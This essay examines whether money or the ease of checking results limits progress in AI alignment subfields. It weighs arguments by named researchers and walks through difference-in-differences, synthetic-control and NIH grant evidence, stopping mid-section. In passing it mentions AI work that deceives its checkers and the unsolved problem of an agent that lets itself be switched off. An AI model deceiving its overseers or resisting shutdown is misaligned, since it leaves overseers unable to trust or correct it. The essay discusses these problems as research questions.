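# Funding Shocks as Tests of Whether Resources Limit AI Alignment Research

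## What is being compared, and what is the dispute about?

AI alignment research studies how to build artificial intelligence systems that do what people intend. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that funds this work, says such systems should also cause no harmful side effects and stay under the control of the people overseeing them. Methods that work on today's models may fail on more capable ones, so much of the research concerns systems that do not exist yet.

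Some subfields of AI alignment research, meaning lines of research with their own methods and literature, have advanced faster than others. The faster ones tend to have more resources, such as money, researchers, computing power and access to AI models. They also tend to have higher checkability, which means that other people can tell sooner and more reliably whether a result is right and useful. Researchers disagree about which of the two explains the difference in speed, and the answer affects how funders should spend. A large grant should speed up the slow subfields if they only lack resources, but it may mostly produce more papers if nobody can tell their good results from their bad ones.

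### Four subfields

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing by examining the numbers inside it. For example, they might find a pattern of internal activity that appears whenever a text mentions a certain city, suppress it, and see whether the model's output changes as they predicted. A narrow claim like this is fairly quick to test, but a claim to have found everything dangerous in a model is not.

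Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot judge unaided. In a talk titled *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, describes it as trying to train AIs to help with supervision. In one proposed method, debate, two models argue against each other in front of a human judge, in the hope that each will expose flaws the judge would have missed.

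Preference-based training is the most commercial of the four. People compare pairs of answers from a model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the first model then learns to produce answers that the second scores highly. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and companies use it to turn raw language models into usable assistants.

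Agent foundations is mathematical work on idealised decision-makers, most of it independent of any particular AI system. A typical problem is to specify mathematically an agent that lets people switch it off but does not try to get itself switched off. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), for years the main organisation in this subfield, worked on that problem but did not solve it.

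### The case that resources are the limit

The best-known numbers for the resources view come from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023). He estimated that there were about 300 alignment researchers, compared with perhaps 100,000 people working to make machine learning more capable, and argued that alignment was solvable but too few people were working on it. The larger figure was a guess, supported by the 30,000 people who attended a single conference, and both figures are now old. A commenter on another forum post, *PSA*, also estimated that a few hundred people worked directly on alignment, and added that far more investment had gone into incremental improvements than into methods that could scale indefinitely.

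The small number of alignment researchers does not by itself show that adding more would help. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano, one of the developers of RLHF, gave a reason to think it might. He argued that society has put very little total effort into alignment, and that MIRI would probably fail at most of the problems that established sciences routinely solve. MIRI's failure to find the off-switch formula is therefore weak evidence that no such formula exists. In Christiano's view, nobody yet knows how hard alignment is, because nobody has worked on it at the scale of other sciences.

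Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research, holds a more recent version of this view. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, a 2026 news report, quotes him as writing that risk is "very elastic to how much people try". He also told the outlet that basic scalable oversight methods had worked better than he expected, even though less effort had gone into them than he had hoped. The second remark is more useful here because it is about research. The first also covers political will and international coordination, which could lower risk without speeding up any alignment subfield.

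### The case that checking is the limit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, stated the opposite view most bluntly in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He wrote that the field has no way to recognise real progress, so a billion dollars would produce mostly noise and obscure what little progress there was. He blamed this on researchers choosing problems on which they can appear to succeed, publishing papers that claim success, and getting funded by people who cannot tell the difference. He also doubted that hiring the stars of other sciences would help much, because they earned their reputations in fields where bad results are quickly exposed and might do worse without that feedback. He had slightly more hope for large prizes paid after good work appears, though somebody would still have to recognise the good work.

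A reader raised a similar objection in reply to Aschenbrenner's essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*. The reader took him to be treating alignment as a problem that money and better machine-learning talent would fix, and did not find the idea promising.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at UK AISI make a more careful argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where success is verifiable and experts agree on the right answer, from fuzzy tasks, where reasonable experts may disagree. Deciding what an experiment implies about a future AI system is a fuzzy task. Researchers who work on capabilities, meaning how powerful a model is, can train a model, score it on a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Alignment researchers cannot do the equivalent because they want to know whether a deployed model would do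 serious harm, and they cannot safely deploy it to find out. They rely instead on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much it reveals.

Bowkis and colleagues also describe a difficulty with combining evidence. Ten reassuring experiments provide much less evidence than ten independent ones if they all rest on the same mistaken assumption, and it is hard to know how much they share. Other sciences have gone wrong for long periods. For example, nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted an invisible medium that carried light, until later experiments and theory forced them to drop it. Decades of error were tolerable in physics, but an overconfident verdict on a very capable AI system might lead people to deploy it before anyone found the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues are writing mainly about research done by AI agents, where they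 expect errors to be harder to spot, but they say that human researchers make undetected errors on these tasks too.

### Is judging research easier than producing it?

Much of the argument depends on whether checking an alignment result takes far less effort than producing it. If it does, low checkability looks like a minor problem that a modest budget could fix.

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Leike argued that checking work is easier than producing it. His best data come from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference that tested its reviewing by giving some submissions to two committees. A paper takes over 1,000 hours to write, by Leike's estimate, and its reviews take about 12 hours in total. The committees still agreed on 77 per cent of decisions to accept or reject. He also pointed out that if checking were no easier than producing, a person who solved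 alignment could not convince anyone else of it, and every developer would have to solve the problem for itself. Christiano agreed, writing that verification is much easier than generation in virtually every domain of research and development.

The conference figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of papers by lottery would agree on more than 60 per cent of them, because both would reject most papers. Committees can also agree because they make the same mistakes. Leike himself wrote that his examples do not establish the principle for alignment research. He added that checking may get much harder when the author is trying to deceive the checker or the checker cannot run the code to see what it does.

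John Wentworth, who researches the theory of agents, disputed the principle in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He traced the intuition behind it to NP, a class of computer science problems that includes solving certain equations and guessing a password. NP is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to verify, so examples drawn from it are ones in which verifying is easy. Leike's essay itself gives a counterexample, since writing your signature is easier than judging whether a given squiggle is your signature.

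Leike and Christiano are probably right that checking work usually takes less effort than producing it. The checkability view can still hold, because Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with checks that are wrong in the same direction each time. A reviewer who needs 12 hours to check a paper but shares the author's mistaken assumption will still approve it, and hiring more reviewers who share that assumption does not help.

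### People who hold some of both

Few of these people hold only one of the two views. Christiano thinks alignment has had too little effort, but he also wrote that companies will probably be able to build valuable AI products without solving it. In that case, nobody will be forced to confront the problem in time, and researchers will have to rely on careful reasoning more than those in most sciences do.

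Leike's position mixes the two in another way. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), he listed areas of alignment research where progress has become measurable. One is the behaviour of released models, which Anthropic now tests by having one AI system try to provoke another into misbehaving while a third grades the result. But his team had made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its scalable oversight research had focused on them for much of 2025. A supporter of the checkability view could cite this as a case where effort produced little progress. However, this is one team's experience over less than a year, and Leike's own guess at the cause is narrower. He suggests that the fuzzy tasks for which his team has reliable answers may not be ones where extra reasoning helps.

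His list also shows that checkability can change. A whole line of work became easier to judge after Anthropic's researchers spent time building an automated test. Checkability can also fall. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at UK AISI, is a co-author of the paper on automated alignment. In *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, a 2026 interview, he argues that people can usually tell whether a model's work is good only until models pass human intelligence.

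Irving names both causes, resources and feedback. In 2026 he co-founded Resolution, a nonprofit for alignment theory and closely related experiments. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, Resolution's post about its first large grant, says that AI developers are moving very fast "using tighter feedback loops and more resources", and Resolution intends to acquire both. Its launch announcement presents theory partly as a way to check research, since proofs and experiments rule out different kinds of false progress. According to Reed's summary of the interview, Irving thinks AI companies neglected theory because they had repeatedly succeeded by empirical tinkering. If so, companies put resources into the work that gave them feedback, so the two causes were not separate.

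### Why comparing subfields stalls

A cross-subfield comparison can't easily show whether progress depends on funding or on checkable results, because subfields that have one tend to have the other.

Preference-based training has advanced further than agent foundations, and any of several differences between them could be the reason. In 2022 OpenAI used about 50,000 human comparisons to train a language model this way. By Leike's account, this raised the model's scores with human raters as much as making it over 100 times larger would have. Anyone with raters could see the improvement. The method also had an obvious use in a product, which brought in company money, and a newcomer with ordinary machine-learning training could start contributing soon after reading the papers. Agent foundations has little money, no product, no quick test and few newcomers.

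Comparing more subfields is only of limited help. Well-funded subfields tend to have results that are easier to check, be closer to commercial use and attract more newcomers, and they often have a longer experimental record. The correlation with age is the weakest of these, since agent foundations is older than most work on language models. With only a handful of subfields and about as many candidate explanations, several explanations will fit the facts equally well. The causes also reinforce one another. Funders like results they can judge, early results attract funders, and the money pays for better tests.

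Even the measure of research output varies. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, and noted that their method left out the online forums where some communities conduct much of their discussion. Counting only journal and conference papers would make a subfield that publishes on forums appear to produce little research.

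### A change within one subfield

The alternative is to study a single subfield and see what happens when its resources suddenly change. Suppose someone wants to know whether water limits the vegetable crop in a town's allotments. They can't find out by comparing well-watered plots with dry ones if the well-watered plots also have the best soil. Then the water company replaces an old pipe under one side of the road, for reasons unrelated to vegetables, and the plots on that side get 50 per cent more water. This is a natural experiment, an event outside the investigator's control that changes one factor for some plots and not for others.

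The plots across the road are the comparison group, and they show what would have happened without the new pipe. If their harvest rises by 5 per cent in a sunny year while the harvest on the pipe's side rises by 15 per cent, the extra water probably accounts for about 10 percentage points of the increase. The dose is the amount of extra water relative to what the plots already had, here 50 per cent. Dividing 10 by 50 gives an elasticity of output of 0.2, which means that each extra one per cent of water raised the harvest by about 0.2 per cent. An elasticity near one would suggest that water was the main limit on the crop, while one near zero would suggest that the main limit was something else, such as the soil.

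The comparison is between alignment subfields or teams with different supplies of money, staff or computing power. A funding shock is a sudden, datable rise or fall in that supply, such as a new grant round or the collapse of a funder. Shocks help separate the effect of resources from the effect of how easily results can be checked. Interpretability results, for example, are about as easy to check in the month after a grant as in the month before, so checkability is a poor explanation for a jump in output soon afterwards. This advantage shrinks if the grant pays for better tests, and it disappears if the funder chose the subfield because its output was about to rise anyway.

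How an elasticity bears on the dispute depends on what counts as output. Christiano's argument allows for more effort to bring real progress. Yudkowsky also predicted plenty of output, most of it noise, so a rise in the number of papers is compatible with both views. A flat response would also be ambiguous, because output won't rise if grant recipients can't find anyone to hire, however easy the results are to check. Resolution's founders say that a shortage of experienced researchers is already one of the bottlenecks to spending the money available.

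## Why might a change within one subfield say more than a comparison between subfields?

A short equation shows exactly where cross-subfield comparisons get stuck, and what a funding shock can add. Let Y be a subfield's research output in a year, R its resources and V its checkability, and suppose that

ln Y = a + b ln R + c V + (other traits)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so doubling a number always adds 0.693 to its logarithm, whatever its starting value. Since output and resources both appear as logarithms, b is the elasticity of output. The coefficient c is the gain from checkability at a given level of resources, and a is a constant that all subfields share. The other traits include a subfield's age, its commercial uses and how easily newcomers can join.

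### One equation, two unknowns

Take two invented subfields. A has ten times B's resources. Other researchers can check A's results but not B's, so V is 1 for A and 0 for B. A produces 50 units of output a year and B produces 2. Suppose for now that they have the same other traits. Subtracting B's equation from A's removes the constant and leaves ln 25 = b ln 10 + c, which is

3.22 = 2.30b + c

The measurements of A and B fit if resources explain everything, with b at 1.4 and c at 0. They fit equally well if checkability explains everything, with b at 0 and c at 3.22, in which case being checkable makes a subfield 25 times as productive. A compromise, with b at 0.7 and c at 1.61, fits just as well. Measuring A and B more carefully can't show which explanation is right, because there is only one equation for two unknowns.

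A third subfield helps only if its money and checkability don't go together the way they do in A and B. One with A's money and B's checkability would be enough in this model, because its output could differ from A's only through c. But such subfields are rare, and whatever keeps one funded, such as a determined patron, may also affect its output.

### Doubling A's resources

Suppose a funder doubles subfield A's resources, and A's output rises from 50 units to 80 over the following year. Some of that rise might have happened anyway, for example because better AI tools made everybody's research faster. Over the same year, average output in a comparison group of subfields that got no new money rises by 25 per cent, from 20 units to 25.

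In logarithms, A's output rose by ln(80/50), or 0.470, and the comparison group's by ln(25/20), or 0.223. The doubling added 0.693 to the logarithm of A's resources. So

b = (0.470 − 0.223) / 0.693 ≈ 0.36

The numerator is the difference-in-differences, A's change minus the comparison group's change, and the denominator is the dose. Baker, Callaway and colleagues (2026), in *Difference-in-Differences Designs*, call difference-in-differences arguably the most popular design for studying cause and effect without a true experiment. If b is 0.36 for both subfields, the earlier equation gives c ≈ 2.4. A's tenfold advantage in resources would then explain a factor of about 2.3 in its output, and something else would explain the remaining factor of 11.

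When we subtract A's earlier output from its later output, c drops out because A's checkability was 1 both before and after the grant. A's age, its commercial uses and every other fixed trait drop out in the same way, so it doesn't matter that A was more productive than the comparison group to begin with. Subtracting the comparison group's growth then removes anything that sped up all the subfields equally, such as the better AI tools. Anything else that changed for A alone at about the time of the grant remains, and the estimate of the money's effect includes all of it.

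*What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) sets out the assumptions the method needs to give the right answer. The main one is parallel trends, meaning that A and the comparison group would have grown equally without the grant. The grant must also have had no effect before it began, and no effect on the comparison group. Researchers cannot observe how A would have grown without the grant, so they cannot confirm parallel trends directly.

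Whether trends are parallel also depends on whether growth is measured in percentages or units. The calculation above assumes equal percentage growth, so without the grant A would have reached 62.5 units. If subfields instead tend to grow by equal numbers of units, A would have added 5, like the comparison group, and reached 55. The elasticity would then be 0.54. As Roth and colleagues point out, trends that are parallel in levels are generally not parallel in logarithms, and it is often unclear which to expect. The problem is worse when the groups start far apart, as alignment subfields do.

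### What the estimate leaves out

The shock to A measures the effect of resources but not of checkability, which hardly changed in A. Subtracting the estimated effect of resources from the gap between A and B leaves 2.4, which includes the effects of all their other differences. If A also has a product to sell and a steady supply of newcomers, the 2.4 includes those effects too. Measuring c the same way would require a sudden change in checkability, such as a new automated test, in a subfield whose resources stayed the same.

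Even a slight change in checkability could distort the estimate of b. Suppose the funder spent part of the grant on better tests, which raised V from 1 to 1.05. With c at 2.4, this increase alone would add 0.12 to the logarithm of A's output, about half of the 0.247 that the formula attributed to resources.

A harder problem for the dispute about alignment is that b itself may depend on checkability. Extra money may do more in a subfield where researchers can tell good results from bad ones and build on the good ones. One way to write this is to add a term to the model:

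ln Y = a + b ln R + c V + d (V × ln R)

A's elasticity is now b + d and B's is only b. The shock to A gives b + d = 0.36, which fits b = 0.36 and d = 0, but also b = 0 and d = 0.36. Giving B ten times its resources would raise its output from 2 units to about 4.5 in the first case and leave it unchanged in the second. Yudkowsky's claim that a billion dollars would mostly produce noise concerns a field in B's position, so a successful grant to A does not refute it.

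The error could also run the other way. Subfield A may already have all the staff and computing power it can use, while an underfunded B might get more from each extra pound. Roth and colleagues note that the standard method estimates the average effect on the units that received the treatment, which can be quite different from the effect on other units.

In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) studied laboratories whose main grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) came up for renewal. Some renewals arrived more than 30 days late. In laboratories with a single such grant, the delay made staff about 40 per cent more likely to drop out of employment in the United States. In laboratories with several, it had no detectable effect on employment. Averaging across all the laboratories would hide this difference, and the same could happen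 with alignment teams, since some depend on one funder while others are part of large companies.

A funding shock can show how much a particular sum did for one subfield over a given period. That helps a funder decide whether to give subfield A more money. It helps less with deciding whether to fund subfield B, and it doesn't show how much of the gap between A and B comes from differences in how easily their results can be checked.

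### Why a before-and-after comparison is not enough

The simpler method of looking only at A, without the comparison group, gives an elasticity of 0.470/0.693, or 0.68, in the invented example. This is almost twice the better estimate. AI alignment is growing so fast that nearly any grant would look successful by this method.

Ecologists have measured how much the choice of study design matters. In *Quantifying and addressing the prevalence and bias of study designs*, Christie, Abecasis and colleagues (2020) collected 49 environmental datasets with measurements from before and after some event, at both affected and unaffected sites. They then imitated weaker designs by leaving out some of the data. They kept only the affected sites to get a before-and-after comparison, and only the later measurements to get a cross-sectional one, which is like comparing subfields at one time.

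They estimated how much the bias of each design varied between datasets. When sites were not randomly assigned, the standard deviation of the bias was 0.645 for before-and-after comparisons, 0.091 for cross-sectional ones and 0.017 for difference-in-differences. The true effects had a standard deviation of 0.700, so the typical error of a before-and-after comparison was almost as large as the effects it was supposed to measure. *Widespread Underestimation of Drought Impacts on River Ecosystems* cites earlier simulations with similar results, in which before-and-after and cross-sectional designs got the direction of an effect right 70 per cent of the time, against 100 per cent for a design that combined the two.

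In these results, changes over time don't always beat comparisons between places. Christie and colleagues advise researchers who can't do both to choose a cross-sectional comparison over an uncontrolled before-and-after one. It is less certain that difference-in-differences beats a cross-sectional comparison, because the uncertainty ranges for their biases overlap. The model also assumes that each design's biases average out to zero, which nobody can verify without randomised experiments. Cross-sectional comparisons would probably do worse in alignment than in ecology, because ecologists usually pick unaffected sites that resemble the affected ones, and agent foundations resembles preference-based training much less than one stretch of river resembles the next.

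### Trends before the grant

Researchers usually use an event-study plot to check for problems. It shows the gap between the funded subfield and the comparison group in each year before and after the shock, relative to the gap in the last year before the shock. The figures below for A are invented, and the grant arrives just after year 0.

| Year | Output of A | Comparison average | Ratio | Log gap relative to year 0 |
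|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 32 | 12.8 | 2.5 | 0 |
| −1 | 40 | 16 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 0 | 50 | 20 | 2.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 80 | 25 | 3.2 | 0.247 |

On the plot, the points for years −2 to 0 lie at zero, and the point for year 1 jumps to 0.247. An investigator hopes for this pattern because if A had been pulling ahead before the grant, the early points would slope upwards towards year 0, and at least part of the jump could be the old trend continuing.

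A flat trend before a grant is some evidence that the grant caused a later change, but it isn't proof. Roth and colleagues repeat an example from other economists, in which boys and girls grow in parallel until about age 13 and then diverge. Bar mitzvahs happen at that age but don't cause the divergence. The same problem could arise in alignment if a new kind of AI model made research in one subfield much easier in the same year that the subfield received a grant.

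Noisy data can also hide an existing trend. Suppose a grant has no effect, but A was already gaining steadily on the comparison group. Roth and colleagues show that if a test would detect this trend before the grant only half the time, the study will also find a false effect of the grant half the time, ten times the error rate researchers normally accept. In simulations based on papers from three leading economics journals, trends this hard to detect often produced biases at least as large as the estimated effects.

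A better practice is to ask how large a departure from parallel trends would overturn the result. Suppose A's log output had been growing by 0.10 a year more than the comparison group's. If that difference continued, it would account for 0.10 of the 0.247, and b would fall to about 0.21. To remove the effect entirely, the difference would have to grow to about two and a half times its size before the grant. Roth and colleagues describe a method by Rambachan and Roth that uses this reasoning to calculate a range for the effect, while also allowing for sampling error.

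Grants often reach different teams in different years. The traditional regression then uses teams that already have funding as part of the comparison for newly funded ones, and in extreme cases it can produce a negative estimate when every true effect is positive. Economists have developed estimators that avoid this problem, which seems to matter less in practice than they feared. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, reran 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers and found a correlation of around 90 per cent between the traditional and newer estimates, although 12 to 15 per cent changed sign. An alignment study should use the newer estimators, but its choice of comparison group will probably matter more.

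### How funders choose

Funders try to back subfields that are about to make progress, and this may be the most serious threat to the parallel trends assumption in alignment research. If a funder chooses subfield A because it expects A's output to rise, that output would probably have grown faster than the other subfield's even without the money. Choosing A because it has always been more productive is not a problem, since a fixed advantage cancels when we compare changes in output.

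Suppose A's researchers had just found a new technique that would have raised their output by 20 per cent beyond the common trend even without the grant. The technique would account for 0.182 of the 0.247, and the elasticity would fall from 0.36 to 0.09. The event-study plot may still be flat before the grant, because the technique had not yet led to papers. Records of the funder's reasoning can help detect this problem, as can the output of similar teams in A that the funder turned down. If those teams also sped up, the technique is a better explanation than the money.

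The reverse can happen when a funder or company cuts a team after a bad year. Output often recovers from a bad year by itself, so the cut will look less harmful than it was. Investigators can introduce a similar error by choosing comparison subfields whose output matched A's in the year before the grant. Some of those subfields will have matched only because they had an unusually good or bad year, and their output will return to normal afterwards.

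The best remedy is to find funding that changed for reasons unrelated to a subfield's prospects. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2015) used quirks in the NIH's grant review rules that arbitrarily gave some research areas more money than others. Tham and colleagues compared only laboratories whose renewals had succeeded, so the groups differed in when the money arrived, not in whether they had won it. A near-miss comparison, between applicants who barely won and those who barely lost, serves the same purpose.

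### When the effect starts

A grant can change research before any money arrives. Tham and colleagues report that a successful NIH application typically takes 8 to 20 months to produce funds. Researchers who expect a grant may start early. If this had raised A's output from 50 to 55 in the year before payment, the estimated elasticity would fall from 0.36 to 0.22. Researchers may also delay work until the grant can fund it. If this had cut A's output from 50 to 45, the estimate would rise to 0.51.

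*Refining the Notion of No Anticipation in Difference-in-Differences Studies* (2025) separates the decision to act from the action itself, which for a grant means separating the award from the payment. If trends would have been parallel without the award, the usual estimate is wrong by exactly the effect the award had before the money came. The simplest response is to move the start date back to before anyone could have reacted, as Abadie (2021) recommends in *Using Synthetic Controls*. Abadie notes that this does no harm if the method lets the effect vary from year to year, because years before any reaction will show effects near zero.

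On an event-study plot, anticipation looks like a rise or dip shortly before the payment, but a subfield that was already pulling ahead can look the same. *A Joint Analysis of Sensitivity to Anticipation and Parallel Trends Violations* (2026) points out that the pattern may reflect either problem or both. Dated evidence from outside the plot can help tell them apart. Anticipation is more likely if the rise began in the month of the announcement and the teams that sped up were the ones that had won funding.

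Research also takes time to publish. A grant may pay for hiring in its first year, experiments in its second and papers in its third, so published output would stay flat before it rose. An investigator who stopped after a year would wrongly conclude that resources made no difference. A dissolved team's papers may keep coming out long after its members have left, so a drop in output would also appear late.

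Counting papers when researchers first post them shortens the delay. In *Science under Threat?*, Rohner, Vanden Eynde and Widmer (2026) studied how economists reacted in 2025 to reports that US agencies were screening research for flagged words. They used working papers, which economists release before journal review, so that the dates would be close to the time of writing. Abadie suggests using leading indicators when the final outcome is slow to appear. For alignment, these might be new hires or released code, although they measure activity and may be a poor guide to the quality of the research.

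### Money that arrives with other things

A large grant round usually brings more than money. The funder may also publish a list of problems it wants solved, hold a conference, and make a neglected subject look respectable. If output then rises, the list or the publicity could have caused the increase.

Rohner and colleagues studied a bundle of this kind, in which the list of flagged words came with executive orders, grant screening and later grant cancellations. The researchers compared economists at universities that depended heavily on federal money with those at universities that depended on it less, and attributed the difference to the whole policy change rather than the list alone. They found that the use of flagged words also fell in papers without federal funding, which suggested that lost grants were not the main cause.

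Alignment researchers could run a similar check. If publicity or a new list of problems caused the change, output should rise among people in the subfield who received no money. If money caused it, the rise should be concentrated among recipients, and should generally be larger for those whose grants were large relative to what they already had. Neither check is conclusive, because recipients may be the people who took the most interest in the list.

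### Effects on the comparison group

Alignment is a small field, so a grant to one subfield can easily affect the others. Suppose A uses its new money to hire people from the comparison group, which therefore grows by 25 per cent instead of 30. The comparison group's slower growth makes A's grant look more effective than it was, and using the 30 per cent figure would lower b from 0.36 to 0.30. Spillovers can also make a grant look less effective than it was. If A releases a tool that everybody uses, and the comparison group would have grown by only 15 per cent without it, the true value of b is about 0.48.

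An investigator could use lists of staff and co-authors to track people moving between subfields, and citations or software downloads to track the spread of tools. The affected subfields can then be dropped from the comparison, but the subfields closest to A are the most likely both to lose staff to it and to share its other ups and downs, which makes them useful comparisons. Abadie describes the same tension in studies of neighbouring regions. If the affected subfields have to stay in, the direction of the spillover at least shows whether the estimate is too high or too low.

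Relabelling can also create a rise without any extra research. Suppose 10 of A's 80 units are projects that researchers would have done anyway but would previously have called general machine learning. A's real output is then 70, and b falls from 0.36 to 0.16. If relabelling explains the rise, the same researchers' output in general machine learning should drop as A's output goes up, and their new papers should use similar methods to their old ones.

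Rohner and colleagues tried to separate changes in wording from changes in subject. About half of the decline they found within the United States came from papers whose central question concerned gender, race or the environment. This suggests that more than incidental wording had changed, but the measure still relied on the list of flagged words, so a paper that studied gender without using any of them would also have counted towards the decline. They therefore had a language model classify the subject of each abstract without using the list. A study of alignment grants could likewise sort papers by the work they report and ignore terms that the funder had made fashionable.

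### Building a comparison for one subfield

No alignment subfield closely matches another. Synthetic control, a method Abadie helped develop, addresses this by comparing the funded subfield with a weighted average of several unfunded ones. The weights are zero or more, add up to one, and are chosen to best reproduce the funded subfield's history before the funding shock.

For example, suppose A's output had been growing by 16 per cent a year, subfield C's by 20 per cent and subfield D's by 10 per cent. Weights of 0.6 on C and 0.4 on D reproduce A's growth. If C then grows by 35 per cent and D by 10 per cent in the year of the grant, synthetic A grows by 25 per cent, and any growth in the real A beyond that is the estimated effect of the grant. A real study would also match several years of growth and other traits.

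Abadie and his co-authors used a synthetic control to estimate how the 1990 reunification affected income per person in West Germany. Their synthetic West Germany was 42 per cent Austria, 22 per cent the United States, 16 per cent Japan, 11 per cent Switzerland and 9 per cent the Netherlands. Readers can see these weights and dispute them. For instance, if reunification also hurt Austria's economy, the estimate understates the damage to West Germany.

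Abadie recommends several tests. One is to pretend that the event happened earlier. When he and his co-authors moved reunification back to 1980, the real and synthetic countries still stayed close until about 1990. Another is to leave out each comparison unit in turn, and the German estimate remained negative whichever country they dropped. Investigators can also pretend that each unfunded unit received the treatment. If several alignment subfields without a grant show jumps as large as A's, A's jump is weak evidence that the grant worked. With only a handful of subfields, even the largest jump could easily be chance.

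Synthetic control needs a long and fairly steady record before the shock. With only two or three years of data, some set of weights may fit A's history closely by luck. If A produces far more than every other subfield, no weighted average of the others can reach its level, though using growth rates or departures from each subfield's own average can help. Ferman and Pinto (2019), in *Synthetic Controls with Imperfect Pre-Treatment Fit*, found that using departures from the average can do substantially better than difference-in-differences. But they also showed that when the fit is imperfect, synthetic control is generally biased if the choice of whom to treat depended on unobserved causes of the outcome, such as an unpublished result that led a funder to back A.

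Investigators must also choose which subfields can receive a weight, and according to *Assessing the Sensitivity of Synthetic Control Treatment Effect Estimates to Misspecification Error* (2020), such choices can change results dramatically. Abadie points out that the weights depend only on data from before the event, so an investigator can publish them before anyone knows how the funded subfield turned out. This safeguard would suit alignment grants well.

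### When comparing subfields works better

Some effects of resources are too slow for a funding shock to reveal. A one-off grant can buy computing time within weeks, but it takes years to train researchers, build shared software and establish a literature that newcomers can learn from. People may also respond less to money they expect to run out. For example, they might not move to a subfield where only two years of salary are certain.

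Differences between subfields reflect many years of unequal funding, so they include these slow effects. If the elasticity of A's output to a doubling of resources is 0.36 in the first year but 0.9 after a decade, an investigator who follows A for only a year will credit too much of the gap between subfields to checkability and A's other traits. Using 0.9 in the original equation reduces the part of the gap that resources don't explain from 2.4 to about 1.15, or from a factor of 11 to a factor of about 3.

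A comparison between subfields is also the only option when no usable change exists. If every subfield receives new money in the same year, there is no unfunded group to compare against, and an uncontrolled before-and-after comparison would probably be worse. It is also hard to learn much about a trait that never changes by studying a single subfield. To study checkability, it makes more sense to compare subfields that have long histories and similar resources but differ in how easily other people can check their results. This comparison would still need an estimate of b, which a funding shock could provide, because no two subfields will have exactly the same resources.

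## What have sudden changes in funding shown in other sciences?

Most of the evidence comes from American medicine. The NIH paid for 28 per cent of US medical research in 2008, and it keeps records of rejected applications as well as funded ones. Every year, its scoring rules also happen to give some similar projects very different amounts of money.

### Applicants near the funding line

Researchers who win grants publish more than researchers who don't, but reviewers try to pick people who would publish more anyway. A near-miss comparison avoids this problem by comparing only applicants who narrowly won with applicants who narrowly lost. At the NIH, a committee scores each application, and each institute funds applications in order of rank until its money runs out. The worst score that still wins funding is called the payline. An applicant who just makes the payline is probably no better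 than one who just misses it, but only the first gets a grant. If large groups of such applicants later differ, the money is the most likely reason.

Some applicants below the payline still get grants, either because officials make an exception or because a second application succeeds. Suppose that 90 per cent of applicants just above the line end up with a grant, against 20 per cent of those just below, and that those above the line publish 0.7 more papers on average. Being above the line raises the chance of a grant by 70 percentage points, so the effect of the grant itself is 0.7 divided by 0.7, or one paper. Economists call this method a fuzzy regression discontinuity.

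Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren were the first to use it to study research grants, in *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (2011). They found that an NIH grant led to about one additional publication over the next five years. That is a small return, given that NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2005 averaged about $1.6 million (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, 2019, the published version of the patent study mentioned earlier). Jacob and Lefgren attributed this to rejected applicants often finding money elsewhere. If so, they measured the effect of an NIH grant compared with a researcher's next-best source of funding, which may be far smaller than its effect compared with no funding.

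Rejected applicants have fewer alternatives in Switzerland, where one national foundation provides by far the largest share of universities' external research funding. *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination* (Heyard and Hottenrott, 2020) studied 20,476 applications to the foundation. It paired each funded researcher with an unsuccessful applicant from the same year who had a similar estimated chance of winning and whose proposals had received similar scores. The funded researchers published about one more article a year than their matches for the next three years, compared with one more over five years for the Americans.

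Selection could explain part of the gap. The Swiss comparison includes people well above the funding line, and scores don't capture everything that reviewers notice. But Jacob and Lefgren's ordinary regression on NIH applicants gave about one publication, the same as their near-miss estimate. The shortage of other Swiss funders is at least as plausible an explanation.

Other countries' results vary even more. *The Impact of Funding through the RF President's Grants for Young Scientists* reports that a Russian programme for young medical researchers had no effect on how much they published or how often others cited them. It also cites a physics programme whose winners gained six more articles than rejected applicants over four years.

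Estimates also depend on whether a study measures the output of universities or of individual applicants. Heyard and Hottenrott cite work by Payne and Siow, who studied universities that received extra federal money through congressional earmarks and well-placed committee members. Each extra $1 million yielded 10 to 16 more articles. At that rate, a $1.6 million grant would produce 16 to 26 articles rather than one. A university's total includes papers by everyone the money paid for, whereas Jacob and Lefgren counted only the applicants' own. Politically connected universities may also have received other help at the time, which would inflate the higher estimate.

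### Windfalls for whole research areas

Azoulay and colleagues studied how much a whole research area gains from extra money, which is the more relevant question for alignment subfields. They defined an area as one NIH institute, which usually covers a disease, paired with one review committee, which covers a scientific approach. For example, cancer research on how cells signal to one another would be one area. They traced the influence of 153,076 grants on patents granted between 1980 and 2012. In an average year, an area had 11 new or renewed grants, worth about $41 million in total.

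To find money that had arrived by luck, they looked at the 25 applications on either side of each institute's payline. If chance decided the winners within this window, an area with six applications in it would win three grants on average. If it wins five, it has a windfall of two grants, or about $3.2 million at the average grant size.

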